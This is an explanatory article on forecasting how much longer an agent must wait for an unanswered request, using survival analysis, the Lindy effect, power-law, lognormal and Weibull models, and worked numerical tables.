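# Falling reply rates and the growing expected wait for human help

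## What does silence tell an agent about how much longer it will wait?

An agent that asks a person for help often cannot continue until it gets an answer. The agent may be an employee who needs a manager's approval, or an AI program that has reached a step only its user can authorise. The question is a pending request until someone answers or withdraws it. If an hour passes without a reply, the agent learns that this reply takes longer than an hour, and it can revise its forecast of the remaining wait.

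Whether an agent should expect a shorter or longer remaining wait after a period of silence depends on how reply times are distributed. A passenger on a punctual railway who has waited ten minutes expects to wait ten minutes less. Someone who sent an email three days ago tends to expect a longer remaining wait than they did at first, and both can be right. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, grew out of the study of deaths and mechanical failures, which is why it uses terms like "hazard". Here the event that ends the wait is a reply, which the agent wants, so a high hazard is good.

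### Four measures of a pending request

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a request is still unanswered a time t after the agent sent it. It starts at 1 and never increases. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* interprets S(t) as either the probability that a single item lasts to time t or the expected fraction of a large population that lasts that long.

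The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which replies arrive at time t among requests still unanswered at t. The share of all requests that receive a reply between t and a slightly later time t + Δ is S(t) − S(t + Δ). Dividing by S(t) gives the share among requests still pending at t, and dividing again by Δ gives a rate per unit of time. As Δ shrinks to zero, this rate becomes h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S′(t) is the rate of change of S at t.

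The expected remaining wait m(t) is the average further wait, given silence up to t. Statisticians call it mean residual life. It equals the integral of S from t onward, divided by S(t):

m(t) = (1/S(t)) ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du

The median remaining wait is the further time within which half of the requests still unanswered at t will get their answer.

An invented log of 100 requests illustrates all four. Every request gets a reply within 96 hours, and the replies are evenly spaced in time between one row and the next.

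| Hours of silence | Still unanswered | Hazard rate (per hour) | Expected remaining wait | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 6.4 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 1 | 50 | 0.28 | 11.3 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 0.17 | 14.6 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | 19.3 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 8 | 16 | 0.047 | 24.0 hours | 14.4 hours |
| 16 | 10 | 0.031 | 28.0 hours | 16.0 hours |
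| 32 | 5 | 0.016 | 32.0 hours | 32.0 hours |

In the four-hour row, 24 of 100 requests are still pending, so S(4) is 0.24. Eight of them get replies in the next four hours, or two an hour, so the hazard is 2/24, or 0.083 per hour. The expected remaining wait is the total time those 24 requests will still spend pending, divided by 24. That total is 80 hours before hour 8, another 104 before hour 16, 120 before hour 32 and 160 after that, which adds up to 464 hours, or 19.3 per request. *Mean Residual Life* (Guess and Proschan, 1985) gives the same method for any set of data, dividing the total time observed after t by the number of units observed after t, and notes that it needs no calculus. The median remaining wait is 9.3 hours, because the number of pending requests falls from 24 to 12 at 13 hours and 20 minutes.

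The mean wait starts at 6.4 hours and the median at one hour. The mean is so much higher because a few replies are very slow, with the five slowest of the 100 requests accounting for half of the total waiting time. An agent will usually get its answer well before the mean wait has passed, but if it plans around the median, it will occasionally be wrong by days.

### Three beliefs about a delay

The expected remaining wait grows with silence in this log, but it need not for other reply times. Suppose three agents all start out expecting an average wait of two hours and differ only in how they think delays are spread around that average. The first believes delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an hour, so most replies arrive close to two hours. The second believes delays are exponential, so the hazard never changes. The third believes delays are heavy-tailed, which means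 their survival function eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Under the particular heavy-tailed distribution this agent assumes, each hour of silence adds half an hour to the expected remaining wait.

| Silence so far | Bell-shaped | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes left | 120 minutes left | 120 minutes left |
| 1 hour | 62 minutes | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
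| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 120 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 3 hours | 11 minutes | 120 minutes | 210 minutes |

Two agents have each waited three hours without a reply and have seen exactly the same evidence, but one expects an answer almost immediately and the other expects to wait another three and a half hours.

Light bulb lifetimes follow the bell-shaped pattern. In *Better Than New*, Downey uses data on 50 bulbs that lasted 1,414 hours on average. Bulbs that had already burned for 1,000 hours lasted another 495 hours on average, and those that had reached 1,500 hours lasted another 213.

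The exponential case rests on a property called memorylessness. If S(t) = e^(−λt) for some fixed rate λ, then the chance of a further s hours of silence after t hours is e^(−λ(t+s)) divided by e^(−λt), which equals e^(−λs) and does not depend on t. The hazard is always λ, the expected remaining wait is 1/λ, and the median remaining wait is about 0.69/λ, or 83 minutes for the agent in the table. No other continuous distribution has this property. Late pregnancy comes close for a while, as Downey shows with some 43,000 births from an American national survey. At the start of week 39, the average time to delivery is 0.68 weeks. For women who have not yet given birth, it is 0.63 weeks a week later and 0.59 a week after that, so each week of waiting shortens the expected remaining time by only seven or eight hours.

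Downey's example of the heavy-tailed pattern is glioblastoma, a brain cancer that kills many patients within months. A patient who has lived a year after diagnosis can expect to live longer from that point than a patient who has just been diagnosed. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, name email replies as a case where most delays are short and some are very long, and they ran an experiment with delays that followed this pattern. A quarter of the delays ended within 0.8 seconds, half within 3.6 and three quarters within 15.9, with a maximum of 90. The median wait was therefore 3.6 seconds at the start, but a participant who had already waited 3.6 seconds faced a median remaining wait of 12.3 seconds.

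Silence never makes the expected time of the reply earlier, whatever the agent believes about reply times. Even the bulb that has burned for 1,000 hours has an expected total life of 1,495 hours, against 1,414 for a new one. The belief determines how much later the expected time becomes. With a bell-shaped belief, an hour of silence makes it later by less than an hour, so the expected remaining wait shrinks. With an exponential belief, it becomes later by exactly an hour, and with a heavy-tailed belief like the one in the table, by more than an hour.

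People seem to make this adjustment without being taught it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) studied how people predict something's total duration or size from how far it has got, and stressed that the right prediction depends on the kind of thing. We expect a man of 75 to live several more years, but a man of 96 not many more. Predicting a film's total takings requires a different rule, because a few films earn vastly more than the rest. According to McGuire and Kable, survey respondents' answers were largely consistent with valid inference from the real distributions.

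With real delays, the expected remaining wait can also fall at first and rise later. Nair, Wierman and Zwart's textbook on heavy-tailed distributions gives the example of email, where a reply usually comes quickly, so the expected remaining wait may well start to rise only after some days of silence. Guess and Proschan tabulate the same pattern in the survival of 72 guinea pigs infected with tuberculosis. The animals' average remaining life was 142 days at the start, 79 days at day 79 and 208 days at day 249. Only six were still alive by then, so the last average is a weak basis for a forecast. An agent's own records will have the same problem for the longest silences, since few requests go unanswered that long.

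### How the hazard and the expected remaining wait fit together

Guess and Proschan separate the two measures by their reach: the hazard at t concerns what happens "just after t", and the expected remaining wait concerns everything after t. One equation connects them. Multiply the definition of m(t) by S(t), so that m(t)S(t) equals the integral of S from t onward. Differentiate both sides:

m′(t)S(t) + m(t)S′(t) = −S(t)

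Then divide by S(t) and write h(t) for −S′(t)/S(t). The result is

m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1

*On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) states the relation in this form. *Lifetime Distribution Identities* (Leemis, 1986) states it as h(t)m(t) = 1 + m′(t).

The two terms on the right have opposite effects on the expected wait. The −1 lowers it because an hour spent waiting is an hour less to wait. The term h(t)m(t) raises it because requests that receive replies leave the pool with no wait left, so the average among those that remain goes up. The same accounting holds over a full hour in the log of 100 requests. At the start, the expected wait is 6.42 hours. The average request spends 0.75 hours pending during the first hour, and half of the requests are still pending at the end of it, with an average of 11.34 hours left. These figures add up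 to the original expected wait, since 0.75 + 0.5 × 11.34 = 6.42.

The equation implies that the expected remaining wait, m(t), grows exactly when it is larger than 1/h(t), the average wait an agent would face if the hazard stayed constant from time t on. If the hazard always falls, replies come more slowly than they would at a constant hazard, so m(t) is always larger than 1/h(t) and the expected remaining wait keeps growing.

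If no reply has come by hour t, the chance of at least x more hours of silence is e raised to minus the total hazard between t and t + x. When the hazard is falling, a window of the same length contains less total hazard if it starts later, so this chance rises with t for every x. The median and mean remaining wait therefore both grow as the silence continues.

An agent can underestimate its remaining wait by assuming that the current reply rate will continue. After four hours of silence in the log, there is one reply per hour for every 12 pending requests, so the agent would expect to wait another 12 hours. The correct figure is 19.3. For some distributions this gap closes as the silence lengthens, but *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* gives a family for which it never does. If the expected remaining wait is m(t) = a + bt, the hazard, or current reply rate, is (1 + b)/(a + bt),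 and the product of the two is always 1 + b. The heavy-tailed agent above belongs to this family with b = 1/2, so its expected wait is always one and a half times the estimate based on the current reply rate.

A growing expected remaining wait does not imply a falling hazard; it is, in Guess and Proschan's phrase, the "less restrictive" condition. Brown (1981), in *Further Monotonicity Properties for Specialized Renewal Processes*, showed this with an example from the theory of randomly recurring events. The expected remaining wait grows in that example, but properties that hold for every falling-hazard distribution fail. A simpler example uses the equation rearranged as h(t) = (1 + m′(t))/m(t). Suppose the expected remaining wait starts at 10 hours, grows by six minutes an hour for five hours, and then grows by a full hour every hour. The hazard falls from 0.11 to 0.105, jumps to 0.19 at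 hour five, and then starts to fall again. Such a delay is possible because the curve meets the conditions Guess and Proschan list for an expected remaining wait. It could arise if a helper comes back from lunch at hour five and deals with a batch of messages. Replies speed up for a time, and anyone whose message was not in the batch faces a long wait.

### Less likely soon, longer to wait, or never

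In everyday talk, people conflate three claims about an unanswered message: that a reply has become less likely to arrive soon, that the remaining wait has become longer, and that no reply will come at all. These claims concern different quantities, and each can be true without the next.

If a helper reads no messages during a meeting from noon until one, the hazard drops to zero at noon, and a reply in the next ten minutes is less likely than it was at half past eleven. But when h(t) is zero, the equation gives m′(t) = −1, so the expected remaining wait shrinks by a minute every minute until the meeting ends. A low hazard lengthens the expected wait only if it is part of a lasting decline, so an agent that concludes from one quiet hour that its wait has grown is assuming that the decline will last.

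A reply can be certain to come even when the expected wait is long. In the log, the chance of a reply in the next hour falls from 50% to under 2%, yet all 100 requests get answers. Whether a reply is certain depends on the total hazard over all future time. The survival function equals e raised to minus the hazard accumulated so far, so if the total is infinite, the function goes to zero and a reply is certain eventually. The total can be infinite even if the hazard falls towards zero. After 100 hours of silence, the heavy-tailed agent puts the hazard at about 0.03 an hour and expects to wait another 52 hours, but under its belief the reply is still certain to arrive.

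If the hazard falls so fast that its total over all time is finite, the survival function levels off above zero. A total of 3, for instance, means about 5% of requests are never answered, as would happen if some messages were lost or ignored. The expected remaining wait is then infinite from the first minute, however quickly the other 95% are answered. The median is much less sensitive to unanswered requests. Adding five of them to the log raises the median wait at the start from 60 minutes to about 71.

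## What is the Lindy effect, and does it apply to a pending request?

The Lindy effect is a pattern in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss their business, but the original "Lindy's Law", which Albert Goldman described in *The New Republic* in 1964, was almost the opposite. The comedians believed that a performer has a fixed stock of material. Someone who appears on television every week uses it up and soon disappears, while someone who saves it for occasional specials can last for decades.

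The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reversed this idea in his 1982 book *The Fractal Geometry of Nature*. He wrote that however much work a person has produced so far, it will on average continue for an equal additional amount. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) thinks it is unclear whether Mandelbrot and the comedians had the same principle in mind.

The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). In his example, a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40, and if it survives ten more years, for another 50. Taleb limited the effect to "non-perishable" things, those with no natural upper limit on their lifespans. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) contrasts ageing, in which a thing's expected remaining lifetime shrinks as it gets older, with "anti-aging", in which that lifetime grows, and connects anti-aging to the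 power laws that economists use to describe inequality.

### When the thing that survives is a silence

The mathematics of the Lindy effect is the same for a book and for a pending request. The longer the book has survived, or the silence has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue. That result reassures a publisher but should worry an agent waiting for a reply, because the agent wants the silence to end.

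Taleb had already applied the idea to unwelcome durations in *The Black Swan* (2007). In his example, a project is expected to take 79 days. If it is unfinished on day 79, it should need another 25 days. On day 100 it should need another 89, and on day 600 another 1,590. Each day of delay adds about three days to the expected remaining time. Similarly, for a refugee waiting to go home, each day without a return moves the expected date further away. Taleb's figures are illustrations, however. Wright (2013), in *The Character of Prediction Errors*, looked for their source and found no sign that Taleb had surveyed late projects.

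The usual explanation of the Lindy effect, that age is evidence of quality, applies to books but not to requests. A book that has stayed in print for a century has passed a market test, whereas the age of a week-old request is evidence that something is holding up the reply. Petrov (2026) applies this reasoning to late projects in *The longer you wait, the longer you should expect to wait*. If a two-week project is still "almost done" after two months, the delay suggests that it belongs to a class of projects with hidden work or bad dependencies.

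Whether the Lindy effect applies to a request depends on how reply times are distributed, not on whether the request is perishable. Ord points out that many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable and still show the effect over much of their lives, because so many die young that the survivors have more expected life ahead of them than newborns do.

### A broad claim and a narrow one

Ord distinguishes two claims that are both called the Lindy effect. The broad claim is that a thing's expected remaining duration grows with its age. The narrow claim is that the expected remaining duration equals the age or, more generally, is a constant multiple of it.

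Taleb's late project and the agent with the heavy-tailed belief satisfy only the broad claim, because in both cases the ratio of expected remaining time to elapsed time changes. The project's expected remaining time is about a third of the time elapsed on day 79 and more than two and a half times the time elapsed by day 600. The agent's expected remaining wait is one and a half times the silence after two hours but only about half of it after 100 hours.

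An agent can use the broad claim only to decide whether to raise or lower its forecast. With the narrow claim, it can calculate the forecast from the age of the request alone, but the result is correct only for one family of distributions.

Taleb later proposed a test that falls between the two. *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (Taleb, 2021) divides the expected total duration of things that have passed some age by that age, and examines the ratio as the age increases. If the ratio settles above 1, the thing is Lindy. If it settles at 1, Taleb classes the thing as thin-tailed and says its remaining life shrinks with age. Lognormal reply times don't fit this scheme, because their ratio settles at 1 but the expected remaining wait eventually grows without limit, only more slowly than the silence. An agent waiting for such a reply would therefore eventually be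 right to expect a longer remaining wait as the silence continues, even though the reply times fail Taleb's test.

### The power law behind the narrow claim

The narrow claim holds for the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. Let s be the shortest possible reply time and let a be a positive number, the exponent. The survival function is then

S(t) = (s/t)ᵃ for every t from s onward

Doubling the elapsed time halves the share of requests still unanswered when a = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when a = 2, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

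The hazard comes from the rate at which S falls. Differentiating gives S′(t) = −(a/t)S(t), and dividing by −S(t) leaves

h(t) = a/t

The hazard, or the chance that a reply arrives in the next minute if none has come yet, is inversely proportional to the time already waited, so it is half as high after two hours as after one.

The chance that a request already t hours old stays unanswered for at least x more hours is S(t + x)/S(t), which works out as (t/(t + x))ᵃ. The shortest reply time s has cancelled, so the forecast depends only on the exponent and on the time already spent waiting. Integrating this chance over all x gives the expected remaining wait:

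m(t) = t/(a − 1), provided that a is above 1

The median remaining wait is the x at which the same chance equals one half. That happens when t + x is 2^(1/a) times t, so

median remaining wait = (2^(1/a) − 1)t

For a request that is two hours old, the exponent makes a large difference:

| | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate (per hour) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a reply in the next hour | 56% | 46% | 33% |
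| Median remaining wait | 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Expected remaining wait | 2 hours | 4 hours | infinite |
| Chance of at least another 24 hours of silence | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.7% |

If the request were eight hours old, each median and each finite mean would be four times as long, and each hazard would be a quarter as high.

Conversely, according to Ord, Eliazar showed that if the expected remaining duration is always p times the age, the distribution must be a Pareto with exponent 1 + 1/p. The equation m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1 gives a short proof. If m(t) = pt, then m′(t) = p, and solving for the hazard gives h(t) = (1 + p)/(pt) = (1 + 1/p)/t, which is the Pareto hazard with a = 1 + 1/p. Since the hazard determines the survival function, no other distribution has this property.

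A pure Pareto distribution gives absurdly short forecasts for a request the agent has just sent. With a = 2 and a shortest reply time of one second, an agent that has waited five seconds expects to wait five more. The Pareto distribution of the second kind avoids this by adding a constant c to the elapsed time t, so that S(t) = (c/(c + t))ᵃ and the expected remaining wait is (c + t)/(a − 1). The agent with the heavy-tailed belief uses this distribution, with a = 3 and c = 4 hours. When t is much larger than c, the expected remaining wait is nearly proportional to t.

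*The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in operations research, identifies the Pareto of the second kind as the only distribution whose median remaining duration grows linearly with the time already elapsed. Its example is the length of strikes, which, like silences, many of the people involved want to end. The distribution is unique only under a further condition that rules out curves that waver slightly around the power law. A median rule compares the survival function only at pairs of points, such as two hours and four hours, so a curve can waver between those points and still obey the rule. Such a curve would make little difference to forecasts.

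### "As long again" on average, or half the time

People often shorten the Lindy effect to the rule that a thing will last as long again as it has lasted so far. For a request, this could mean that either the expected or the median remaining wait equals the silence so far, t. The expected remaining wait, t/(a − 1), equals t when a = 2, while the median, (2^(1/a) − 1)t, equals t when a = 1. One distribution cannot have both exponents, and Ord concludes that anyone who defends this narrow claim must choose between the two versions.

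The choice of a affects what an agent should plan for. With a = 2, three quarters of the requests that are two hours old get a reply within the next two hours. The mean further wait is still two hours because the remaining quarter wait an average of six hours from the two-hour mark, which contributes an hour and a half to the mean. With a = 1, only half of the two-hour-old requests get a reply in the next two hours, and the mean further wait is infinite.

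With a = 1, the mean wait is infinite, but every request eventually gets an answer because the survival function falls to zero. Of the requests still unanswered after two hours, half get a reply within two more hours and nine in ten within 18 more. The mean is infinite because long waits don't become rare fast enough to offset their length, so the waits beyond any given point still add an unlimited amount to the average.

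No agent experiences an infinite average wait, because every agent eventually stops waiting. If it withdraws a two-hour-old request after one more day of silence, its average further wait is 5.1 hours. If it would wait up to a year, the average rises to about 17 hours, and for ten years to about 21. The average depends on the cut-off and is strongly influenced by waits far longer than any on record. Ord therefore considers the median, or the time by which 90% of replies have arrived, a safer summary than the mean when the tail is this heavy.

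An agent's records have the same problem. Any finite log has a finite average, but if reply times follow a power law with a = 1, that average tends to rise as the log grows, because a longer log is more likely to include an extremely slow reply. Nair, Wierman and Zwart note in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that data fitting a distribution with an infinite mean are not uncommon, and that this causes trouble for the many statistical tools that rely on averages. Whether human reply times follow a power law at all has to be determined from measurements.

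### A forecast for an agent with no records

An agent in a new workplace may have no data on past reply times. It can still forecast the remaining wait using only the time it has already waited, based on either of two old arguments. Both lead to the Pareto distribution with a = 1.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, published in 1814, concerns an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws n balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and all of them are white. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance of n white balls in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next ball is white, so the chance that it is black is 1/(n + 2).

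For a pending request, each check of the inbox is a draw and a reply is a black ball. After two empty hourly checks, the chance of a reply by the next one is a quarter, and after ten it is one in twelve. After n empty checks, the chance of at least k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This equals one half when k is n + 1, so the median remaining wait is close to the wait so far. The helper in this model has a fixed chance of replying between checks, and the forecast gets worse because the agent is learning that chance from the empty checks. Ord extends this mechanism to continuous time.

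The rule's estimates depend somewhat arbitrarily on how often the agent checks, because the first check always gets a 50% chance of finding a reply, whether it comes after a minute or an hour. After two hours of silence, an agent that checks hourly puts the chance of a reply in the next hour at 25%, while one that checks every minute puts it at 33%. The difference shrinks with time, and after a day of silence both estimates are about 4%, the same as under the Pareto distribution with a = 1.

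The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the remaining time is three times the elapsed time, and at the end it is one third of the elapsed time. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. He published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 as an application of the Copernican principle, the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special position.

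For a request that is two hours old, the argument gives an even chance that the reply will take between 40 minutes and six hours more. The 95% confidence interval runs from three minutes to 78 hours. Gott tested the 95% version on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the *Nature* paper appeared, and later reported a success rate of 94.55% with one case still undecided. The test supports the stated confidence, but the upper end of the interval is about 1,500 times the lower end, which is too wide to be much use to an agent deciding whether to wait.

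A more serious problem is that the agent did not find its request at a random moment. Gott also expressed the argument in terms of prior beliefs, which makes the problem easy to see. This version first gives every order of magnitude of the total wait T equal weight, so the probability density is proportional to 1/T. It then multiplies by 1/T again, because a visitor who arrives at random is less likely to find a longer-lasting thing at exactly its present age. The result is proportional to 1/T², which is the Pareto with a = 1.

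An agent that sent the request and has watched it since has no reason to multiply by the second 1/T, because it was certain to see the two-hour mark of any wait longer than two hours. Without that factor, the density remains proportional to 1/T, which adds up to infinity over all waits longer than two hours and so gives no probabilities. Gott's argument better suits a colleague who notices a two-hour-old request by chance in someone else's queue. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) finds "a grain of truth" in the argument but denies that it has universal predictive power. Laplace's rule is the better choice for the agent that has been waiting all along, if that agent accepts the assumption about the helper.

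Both arguments stop being persuasive once the agent knows something about how long replies usually take. Ord shows that an estimate of "as long again" can be too low exactly as often as it is too high and still be poor. An agent that repeated this estimate throughout every wait would guess too low during the first half of each wait and too high during the second, whatever the distribution of waits. The same is true of estimates of people's remaining lifetimes, although nobody should expect a man of 80 to live to 160.

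Even a log of 100 requests can improve a forecast. The Pareto with a = 1 implies that half of the requests still pending at two hours will get a reply by hour four. In the log, only a third do (12 of 36). The standard error of that share is about eight percentage points, so the agent has good reason to prefer its own count to the general rule. At hour 16 the log matches the rule, with half of the ten remaining requests getting a reply in the next 16 hours. At hour 64 the rule gives a median of another 64 hours, but every request in the log that is still pending then gets a reply within another 32.

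An agent should therefore forecast from its own records when many of its past requests were pending for at least as long as the current one. Only five requests in the log were still pending at 32 hours. Beyond that point the agent has to assume a shape for the tail of the wait-time distribution, and a power law is only one option.

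## How does the remaining wait grow when reply times are lognormal?

Reply times can also be modeled as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. As many replies then take more than ten times the median as take less than a tenth of it. This pattern arises when many independent factors multiply together. For instance, a busy week might triple a helper's usual delay, and a hard question might double the result.

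Two numbers define the distribution: μ, the natural logarithm of the median reply time, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the reply times. An agent can work out both from two percentiles. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) found in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* that Yahoo Mail users sent half of their replies within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. If the second figure is exactly 90%, σ is ln(1440/47) divided by 1.28, or about 2.67, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Moving one standard deviation from the median then multiplies or divides the reply time by about 14, so about two thirds of replies take between three minutes and eleven hours.

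### A hazard that rises before it falls

Let z = (ln t − μ)/σ, the distance of t from the median in standard deviations on the log scale. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) for the share of the curve below z. The survival function is S(t) = 1 − Φ(z). Differentiating it and dividing by −S(t) gives the hazard:

h(t) = φ(z) / (σt(1 − Φ(z)))

Sweet (1990) argued in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* that some published plots of the hazard rate were incorrect or misleading. For every spread, the lognormal hazard starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls very slowly towards zero.

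The hazard peaks when φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) equals z + σ. With a median of 47 minutes and a σ of 2.67, the peak comes 2.3 seconds after the agent sends its request. On a graph with time in hours, the hazard would seem to fall from the start.

Because the hazard starts at zero, the equation m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1 gives the expected remaining wait an initial slope of −1. The expected wait shrinks until the hazard exceeds 1/m(t), then grows. Tang, Lu and Chew (1999) showed in *Mean residual life of lifetime distributions* that when a hazard changes direction only once or twice, the general shape of the expected remaining wait depends only on its starting value and the starting hazard. In the 47-minute example, the initial dip lasts less than a millisecond, so in practice the expected remaining wait grows from the moment the agent sends the request.

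### Formulas for the remaining wait

The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(μ+σ²/2). To find the mean for requests that have already lasted a time t, we first find their share of the total waiting time. Weighting each request by its length multiplies the bell curve of log times by eʸ, where y is the log time. Completing the square shows that the product is the original bell curve shifted right by σ² and multiplied by the overall mean. Requests longer than t therefore account for a share Φ(σ − z) of all waiting time.

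Multiplying the overall mean by this share and dividing by S(t) gives the average total wait of those requests. Subtracting the time already spent leaves the expected remaining wait:

m(t) = e^(μ+σ²/2) × Φ(σ − z)/(1 − Φ(z)) − t

For the median, let q be the point on the standard bell curve with half of S(t) above it. Then

median remaining wait = e^(μ+σq) − t

After a day of silence in the example, z is 1.28 and a tenth of requests are still pending. Their share of the total waiting time is Φ(2.67 − 1.28), or 92%. The overall mean is 27.7 hours, so their average total wait is 27.7 × 0.92/0.10, or about 254 hours. Subtracting the 24 hours already spent gives an average remaining wait of 230 hours, or 9.6 days. Half of these pending requests have a reply once only 5% of all requests are still waiting. That point has a q of 1.645 and comes at hour 63, so the median remaining wait is 39 hours.

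| Silence so far | Still unanswered | Chance of a reply in the next hour | Median remaining wait | Expected remaining wait | Expected remaining wait if the agent withdraws at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54% | 47 minutes | 28 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 hour | 46% | 22% | 4.5 hours | 58 hours | 34 hours |
| 1 day | 10% | 3% | 39 hours | 9.6 days | 4.9 days |
| 1 week | 2.2% | 0.5% | 7.7 days | 32 days | 10.5 days |

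After an hour of silence, the chance of a reply in the next hour is less than half what it was at the start, and the median remaining wait is almost six times as long. The expected remaining wait is 9.6 days after one day of silence and 14.3 days after two.

Assuming that the reply rate stays at its current level would cause a much larger error here than in the log of 100 requests. After one hour the hazard is 0.32 per hour, which would imply an average further wait of about three hours if it stayed constant, but the expected further wait is 58 hours.

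### Why the mean is so far above the median

At the start, the mean is 35 times the median. This ratio is e^(σ²/2), so it grows very fast with the spread, σ, and would be only 1.6 if σ were 1. As in the log of 100 requests, a few very slow replies raise the mean. About one request in 190 takes longer than 30 days, and those requests account for 55% of all waiting.

If the agent withdraws every request after 30 days, its average wait at the start falls from 28 hours to 16, although the rule affects only that one request in 190. The medians in the table don't change. After a week of silence, the limit cuts the expected remaining wait by two thirds. With the limit, the expected remaining wait must also eventually shrink, since on day 29 the agent has at most one more day to wait.

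Without the limit, about 91% of replies arrive before the initial 28-hour mean, and 85% of the requests still pending after a day get a reply within the next 9.6 days. The mean is still the right figure if every hour of waiting is equally bad for the agent and it plans to wait until the reply arrives.

The mean is also much more sensitive than the median to errors in the data. If 91% of replies arrived within a day instead of 90%, σ would be 2.55 and the mean wait at the start would fall from 28 hours to 20. After a day of silence, the mean remaining wait would be 7.4 days instead of 9.6, while the median remaining wait would fall only from 39 hours to 35. An agent with a small log cannot tell 90% from 91%, so it should give little weight to the exact mean.

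### Slower growth than under a power law

The expected remaining wait grows more slowly under a lognormal distribution than under a Pareto distribution, where it is proportional to the silence so far. When the silence increases sevenfold, from one day to one week, the expected remaining wait becomes only 3.3 times as long. It is 58 times the silence so far after an hour, 9.6 times after a day and 4.5 times after a week.

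For a Pareto distribution, the hazard multiplied by the elapsed time always equals the exponent a. In the lognormal example, this product rises from 0.32 after an hour to 0.66 after a day, 0.89 after a week and 1.08 after 30 days. The distribution therefore resembles a power law whose exponent keeps rising, which makes its tail gradually lighter. At about 12 days, the median remaining wait equals the silence so far, as it would under a Pareto distribution with a = 1. It is longer than the silence before then and shorter afterwards.

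*Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* shows that if the slope of 1/h(t) tends to zero as t grows, the product of the reply rate h(t) and the expected remaining wait m(t) tends to 1. The current reply rate then eventually becomes a reliable guide to the expected wait. Finkelstein (2002), in *On the shape of the mean residual lifetime function*, also examines when the two measures agree in this way. For a lognormal, 1/h(t) approaches σ²t/(ln t − μ), whose slope tends to zero. The expected remaining wait therefore grows roughly like t divided by its logarithm, so its ratio to the silence so far eventually shrinks towards zero.

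With a spread this large, the far-tail result takes a very long time to apply. After a week, the far-tail formula gives an expected remaining wait of about nine days, less than a third of the correct 32. The expected remaining wait stays longer than the time already waited until the request is about 35 years old. An agent that knows reply times are lognormal can therefore ignore the far-tail result and use the full formula.

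### A small spread makes early silence harmless

The right reaction to an hour of silence can be opposite for two helpers with the same median reply time. Suppose the median is still 47 minutes but σ is 0.5, so about two thirds of replies take between 28 and 78 minutes, as might happen at a support desk that handles requests in order. The average wait is 53 minutes, slightly above the median.

The hazard now rises for 83 minutes, by which time 87% of requests have been answered. A new request has an 18% chance of a reply within half an hour. If that half-hour passes without a reply, the chance of one in the next half-hour is 62%, and after a full hour without a reply it is 69%. The expected remaining wait falls from 53 minutes at the start to 30 after half an hour, and reaches its lowest point, 26 minutes, after about 66 minutes.

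After that, the expected remaining wait grows slowly, to 28 minutes after two hours of silence and 32 after three. It returns to its initial 53 minutes after about eight hours, when only about two requests in a million would still be pending. An agent still waiting at that point should suspect that its assumption about the helper was wrong, or that the request never arrived, before relying on the formula.

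Gottfried (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on "On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution"*, warned people who work with real data that serious problems arise when the log-scale spread is high or low. The two helpers show why an agent needs a good estimate of the spread. After an hour of silence, the expected remaining wait is 26 minutes if the spread is 0.5 and 58 hours if it is 2.67, and the agent can't determine which applies from the median.

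### A Weibull curve through the same two percentiles

The Weibull distribution is a common alternative in survival analysis. It has a scale τ and a shape k, and its survival function and hazard are

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)ᵏ) and h(t) = (k/τ)(t/τ)^(k−1)

A Weibull distribution with a shape of 1 is exponential. With a shape below 1, the hazard falls from the start, so the expected remaining wait grows without an initial dip. The tail is then heavier than an exponential's but lighter than a lognormal's.

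The Weibull that also has a median of 47 minutes and 90% of replies within a day has a shape of 0.35 and a scale of 134 minutes. Its hazard falls in proportion to t^(−0.65). The two distributions agree exactly on both percentiles, yet they give different forecasts:

| Silence so far | Median remaining wait, lognormal | Median remaining wait, Weibull | Expected remaining wait, lognormal | Expected remaining wait, Weibull |
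|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 minutes | 47 minutes | 28 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 hour | 4.5 hours | 5.4 hours | 58 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 day | 39 hours | 27 hours | 9.6 days | 2.6 days |
| 1 week | 7.7 days | 3.5 days | 32 days | 6.5 days |

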